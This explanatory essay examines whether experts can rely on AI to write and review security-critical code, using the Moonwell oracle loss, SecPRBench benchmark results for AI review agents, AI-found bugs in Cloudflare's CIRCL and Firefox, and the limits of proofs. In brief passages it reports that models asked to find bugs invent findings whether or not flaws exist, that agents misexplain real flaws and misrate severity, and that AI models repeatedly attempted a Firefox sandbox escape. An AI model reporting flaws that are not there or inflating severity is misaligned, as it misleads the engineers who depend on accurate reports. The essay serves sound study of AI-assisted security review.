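One of these tokens, cbETH, represents a holding of the digital currency ether. Its oracle supplied the price in ether, about 1.12. To get the price in dollars, roughly $2,200, the contracts had to multiply this by the dollar price of ether, about $1,960. On 15 February 2026 Moonwell activated an update that left out the multiplication, and its contracts began to price cbETH at $1.12.

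Automated traders repaid trivial amounts of debt and took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the real price. Other people deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. According to ForkLog, Moonwell said its risk manager promptly cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost nothing. Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million in bad debt, meaning loans that borrowers' collateral no longer covered.

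The update was a routine change to how Moonwell handled prices from the oracle company Chainlink, and it covered many tokens at once. Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) reports that a human reviewer approved the code, that GitHub Copilot reviewed all four changed files, and that 99.1% of governance votes favoured the proposal. The vote is weak evidence of scrutiny, because people can support a routine upgrade without reading its code. The human review is more relevant, but an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer checked how each price was calculated.

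It is unclear whether Claude wrote the faulty line. A Moonwell programmer submitted the change in a pull request that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The smart-contract auditor Pashov then announced that Claude "wrote vulnerable code". *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, repeats the claim that Claude co-authored the faulty code, but AI wrote that summary, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

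The co-author label covers a whole commit, so the programmer could have written the price settings and Claude another part. Pashov later softened his accusation and said even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

The missing multiplication is an implementation logic error if the plan called for prices in dollars, as it must have for the loans to work. To catch the error, a reader would have had to know that this oracle supplied a price in ether. But if the settings for similar tokens nearby included the multiplication, the mistake was closer to a local coding error.

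Moonwell also seems to have had a design problem. In November 2025, an oracle reported that one wrsETH token was worth about $5.8 billion. Someone used the false price to borrow huge amounts within 30 seconds, leaving almost $3.7 million in bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The false price came from Chainlink, not from a change to Moonwell's code.

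Rekt counts three oracle failures in a little over four months, with about $7.8 million in total bad debt. It blames Moonwell for trusting prices without a sanity check. A rule rejecting any sudden, enormous price change would probably have prevented both the wrsETH loss and the cbETH loss, in which the price fell by more than 99.9%. An expert reviewing the design could have insisted on such a rule without reading the line of code that caused the February failure.

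Reading that line closely, or comparing the new price with the market price before the update took effect, could also have prevented the loss. Nobody has shown that Moonwell's reviewer failed to understand the code because an AI had helped to write it, though Rekt asks who is responsible "when AI writes the code and humans approve it without understanding it".

### From three cases to a general pattern

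These cases show that AI drafting can move expert attention away from where errors occur. An expert can think carefully about a security requirement, give the coding to an AI, review the result and still release a login library without the required check. A company can release a web framework whose code almost nobody has read, with flaws that thousands of tests didn't catch.

The cases don't show how often either thing happens. They attracted attention partly because AI was involved. Hacktron examined vinext because its researcher saw the announcement and expected a "goldmine" of flaws. Pashov's post about Moonwell began with Claude's name. If a human programmer had forgotten a redirect check, the flaw might have received only a routine CVE entry. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose projects before knowing whether they contained serious flaws.

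It is also hard to tell how much difference reading the code made. Cloudflare's experts said they read every line of the login library, while almost nobody read vinext, and many more flaws were found in vinext. But vinext was a far larger program, and two security teams examined it within days of its release, so the numbers of known flaws would probably have differed even if people had read both programs equally closely.

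None of the cases includes a comparison with human-written code, so none establishes that AI drafting caused the oversight. Cloudflare's login library comes closest, because its author knew what he had intended and could review every instruction he gave Claude. But the only explanation in the advisory is that he "somehow" forgot.

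## Whether automated checks cover the code that experts do not read

Experts could safely stop reading the implementation if automated checks caught its dangerous errors. Ordinary tests are not enough, since vinext passed about 2,000 of them despite its serious flaws. Static analysis also falls short because it mainly finds known patterns. The most likely replacement for an expert reader is an AI agent that examines each change for vulnerabilities before a project accepts it. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer one.

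### How many flaws AI reviewers find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes to nine widely used projects written in C, C++ or Rust. The projects include Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Of the changes, 258 introduced a vulnerability and seven were repairs that failed to remove one. The projects had accepted all of them and fixed the flaws later, between January 2025 and June 2026.

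Each agent received the changed lines, the programmer's description of the change and a copy of the whole project. It could search the project and run commands but had no internet access, no project history and no hint about the flaw. A typical change altered 173 lines in four files.

In most cases, the researchers confirmed the flaw by running the same attack on the program before the change, after the change and after the later repair. The attack had to work on the version after the change and fail on the other two. People settled the 48 cases that automated checks could not.

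Claude Opus 5.5 graded the agents' reports. An agent earned credit only if it explained what caused the flaw, so a warning about the right line didn't count if it described a different problem. Opus 5.5 was also one of the agents tested, but when an older Claude model graded its reports, the results differed on only seven of the 265 changes.

| Agent | All flaws found (265) | Memory-safety flaws found (125) | Logic errors found (86) | Problems reported per change |
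|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 2.2 |
| Average | 63.3% | 73.1% | 51.5% | 2.5 |

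The top four totals are close enough that chance could explain the differences. A review by Opus 5.5 cost about 44 cents and took under 90 seconds, so many teams could afford to run one on every change.

Together, the eight agents found 242 of the flaws and missed 23. Nine of the 23 were in V8, where the agents' average recall was only 45.2%. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 found 238 between them, and the other five agents added only four. If the agents had missed flaws independently of one another, all eight would almost never have missed the same one. Overly strict grading may explain some of the 23, but the result still gives reason to doubt that several agents will catch what each one misses.

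These results are good, given that the projects' own checks had let all of these flaws through. But the collection may make agents look better than they are, because it contains only flaws that people later found, some of them with AI's help. Undiscovered flaws may be harder to detect. Yang and colleagues also didn't give the changes to human reviewers or report whether people or AI wrote them. The test didn't include web applications or the strongest Claude and GPT-6 models.

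### Why the weakness on logic errors matters

Logic errors made up 13 of the 23 flaws that no agent found. About a third of all the logic errors were in V8, where agents did badly in general. Even excluding V8, every agent found a smaller share of logic errors than of memory-safety flaws, by 4 to 22 percentage points.

Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in isolation, keeps some of a program's data in numbered tables. A change made one function expect table numbers from one numbering scheme, but older code still called it with numbers from another, so the function could use the wrong table. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines cannot see this mismatch. The mix-up of seconds and minutes in the bank's reset link was a similar error.

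Agents had the most trouble with flaws that spread across many files. Their average recall was 69.6% for flaws that could be understood from one file and 38.5% for flaws that required five or more.

This is a problem for a team that gives the design to experts and the code to agents. An expert who reads only the plan cannot see where the code departs from it, and the average agent found only about half of the logic errors. Suppose the unread code contains 50 memory errors and 50 logic errors. An agent with average recall would miss about 13 of the memory errors and 24 of the logic errors. Grok 4.6 would miss 8 and 15. Either way, about two-thirds of the missed errors are logic errors. An expert with only a few hours to read code would therefore probably do more good by tracing how the code enforces the plan's security rules than by looking for missing bounds checks.

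The logic errors in SecPRBench only roughly match what this reference calls implementation logic errors, because the agents had no plan to compare the code with. The agents might do better with a detailed specification, which people who favour reviewing specifications would give them, but nobody has tested that on SecPRBench's changes.

The gap may also be closing. GPT-5.6 Sol found 43.0% of the logic errors, and the newer GPT-6 Sol found 67.4% with the same tools and settings.

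In about 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but got the explanation wrong. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, allowed it to use memory after releasing it. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four said the program never released the memory. An expert who investigated such a report might find the real flaw, but a programmer who accepted it might fix the wrong thing. People who start from an AI review tend to stay with the lines it flagged.

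Human reviewers may still be better at finding some kinds of error. Chromium OS reviewers caught most of the race conditions in that collection, but no agent found more than six of the ten timing flaws in SecPRBench. Ten flaws from different projects are too few for a fair comparison.

### Security tools and false alarms

Yang and colleagues also tested two tools that companies built for security review, and only one helped. Anthropic's tool raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished. It found all ten timing flaws and six of the flaws that all eight ordinary agents had missed. But it typically cost about ten times as much per change and reported 8.4 problems on average instead of 2.5. For each of those six flaws, the correct explanation was in a list of 14 to 32 findings.

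On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Reporting less may also waste less of people's time, but SecPRBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether that happened here.

The agents also reviewed a version of each change that included the later repair. The four best agents still reported at least one problem in 83% to 97% of these repaired changes, though some of those reports may describe other real flaws. The grader never credited an agent with finding the repaired flaw, but this does not show that the agents were accurate, because the grader could give credit only if the flaw was still in the code. It had to answer "no" even when an agent wrongly reported that the repaired flaw was present.

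Checking the reports could take a lot of expert time. If a team merges 100 changes a week, an agent reports two or three problems in each change, and an expert needs five minutes to assess each problem, the checking takes 17 to 25 hours a week. Experts would be examining the implementation again, but only the parts an agent had selected.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running security-focused models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that hedged findings vastly outnumbered solid ones. It reduced the noise by having another agent try to disprove each finding, and by having the model write and run a program that demonstrates the flaw. Cloudflare doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and it deliberately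 set up its system to report too much rather than too little.

Patches need checking too. When Cloudflare let the model write its own, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on.

There is little evidence yet that AI reviewers improve review in ordinary projects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, found that some ways of involving AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality. The study looked at code review in general, so security could be an exception.

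### What AI found in code that experts maintained

CIRCL is Cloudflare's library of experimental cryptography, which few programmers know enough to write. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven bugs that AI tools found in CIRCL. Cloudflare has fixed all seven, though someone else had already reported one of them. zkSecurity sells audits and is developing an AI auditor, so it has an interest in publicising such finds.

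One of the bugs was a rounding error. CIRCL can split a signing key among a group so that, for example, 27 of its 100 members must cooperate to sign something. To calculate each member's share of the key, the code raises that member's number to successive powers. For member 100, the largest is 100^26, or 1 followed by 52 zeros. The code calculated these powers in a format that keeps only about 16 digits and rounds off the rest, but the shares have to be exact. With the wrong shares, the group either could not sign or ended up with shares that did not match the intended key.

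A test with a small group would not reveal the rounding, because in a group of five that needs three signers, the largest power is only 25. The mistake was in a single line, and a note in the code already suggested a method that would have avoided it. The AI rated the bug critical, but Cloudflare rated it low because groups large enough to trigger it are unlikely in practice.

Cloudflare did rate another bug critical. CIRCL can encrypt a message so that only people who meet certain conditions can read it, such as working in the finance department and being in the United States. The code should split the message's secret between the two conditions, so that a reader needs to meet both. Instead it gave the whole secret to one condition and nothing to the other. CIRCL also adds a hidden condition that every user meets to every message, and the whole secret went to that condition. Anybody with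 a key could therefore read every message, whatever its conditions.

This was an implementation logic error. The people who were supposed to read a message still could, so a test of normal use would have passed.

The AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's for only two of the seven bugs, and was higher for four and lower for one. Cloudflare's ratings are an imperfect standard because they partly reflect whether its own services use the code. Still, a team that read only the reports an AI marks as critical would miss some serious flaws and spend time on minor ones.

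zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptography projects and ended up with over a thousand possible bugs. Its biggest bottleneck is now the time its experts need to check them.

Firefox is better evidence about the limits of expert reading, because so many people had examined it. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the browser had undergone decades of security review, static analysis and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 still found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Claude also found 90 other bugs, and some of its findings were logic errors of kinds that fuzzing had not uncovered.

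Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in that month's main release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. One 20-year-old bug that AI found let Firefox keep using memory after releasing it, a kind of error that Chromium OS reviewers usually missed.

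Mozilla bases its severity rating largely on the type of crash, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone. Attackers generally have to combine several bugs to get past Firefox's layers of protection.

These counts don't give the models' recall either, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. In November 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 more flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) says AI helped find them, so people may have done part of the work. Earlier models may have missed these flaws, or Mozilla may have introduced some of them since.

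Public vulnerability counts have risen elsewhere too. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox used to group many internally found memory bugs into one entry and now publishes an advisory for each, so its count would have risen even if the browser had not changed.

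Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the team has seen AI find so far. If that is right, Firefox's experts were able to find these bugs but lacked the time. Unread code would then be a familiar problem that AI drafting makes larger. Mozilla adds that people may not always be able to find such bugs, because programs could become too complex for them to understand as AI does more of the development.

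The method that worked well for Firefox suits some errors better than others. Mozilla's early trials with older models produced too many false alarms. Its current system tries to build a test that triggers each suspected bug. For memory errors, a standard tool can detect when the program touches memory it shouldn't, but that tool doesn't detect a missing permission check.

Firefox also provides some evidence for spending expert time on design. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by altering the templates that the browser uses to build certain objects. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. Mozilla later found in its logs that AI models had tried the same kind of escape many times, and that this one change had blocked every attempt.

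### What safer languages and proofs leave to experts

A team can also rule out buffer overflows and similar errors by choosing a memory-safe language such as Rust, whether a person or an AI writes the code. Memory errors made up 47% of the flaws in SecPRBench, so the benefit is large. Switching languages is harder for old software. Mozilla uses Rust but says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

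Eliminating memory-safety flaws would still leave many of the errors that agents find hardest. CIRCL is written in Go and Wasmtime mostly in Rust, both memory-safe languages. Go lets integers overflow without warning, and another CIRCL bug caused an overflow during multiplication that could corrupt signatures in groups of about 21 or more. Without the memory-safety flaws in SecPRBench, the agents' average recall would have been about 54% instead of 63%.

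Formal verification can rule out logic errors as well. Somebody states a property in exact mathematical terms, and a program checks a proof that the code has this property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For the bank, the property might be that no reset link can change a password twice. With a valid proof, nobody would need to read the code to look for that error.

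But a proof covers only the properties that people state. A proof that every valid link lets the customer choose a new password would succeed even if each link worked twice.

CIRCL's critical encryption bug shows how a correct proof could miss a flaw in real security-critical code, although zkSecurity's audit was not a test of formal verification. Suppose an expert had asked for a proof that everyone who meets a message's conditions can read it. The faulty code had that property, so a correct proof was possible. To catch the bug, the expert would also have needed to specify that nobody else can read the message, and the code would have failed that check.

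Proofs also depend on assumptions. Another CIRCL function checks many people's signatures at once, which is safe only if they all signed different messages. The function relied on the programs using it to check this. A proof about the function could assume that the messages differ, but it would then not protect a program that skipped the check.

Stating the right properties is mostly design work, so experts who no longer read the code could do it. To find out whether the proof's assumptions hold, somebody still has to examine the code that calls the verified function, or prove that this code satisfies them.
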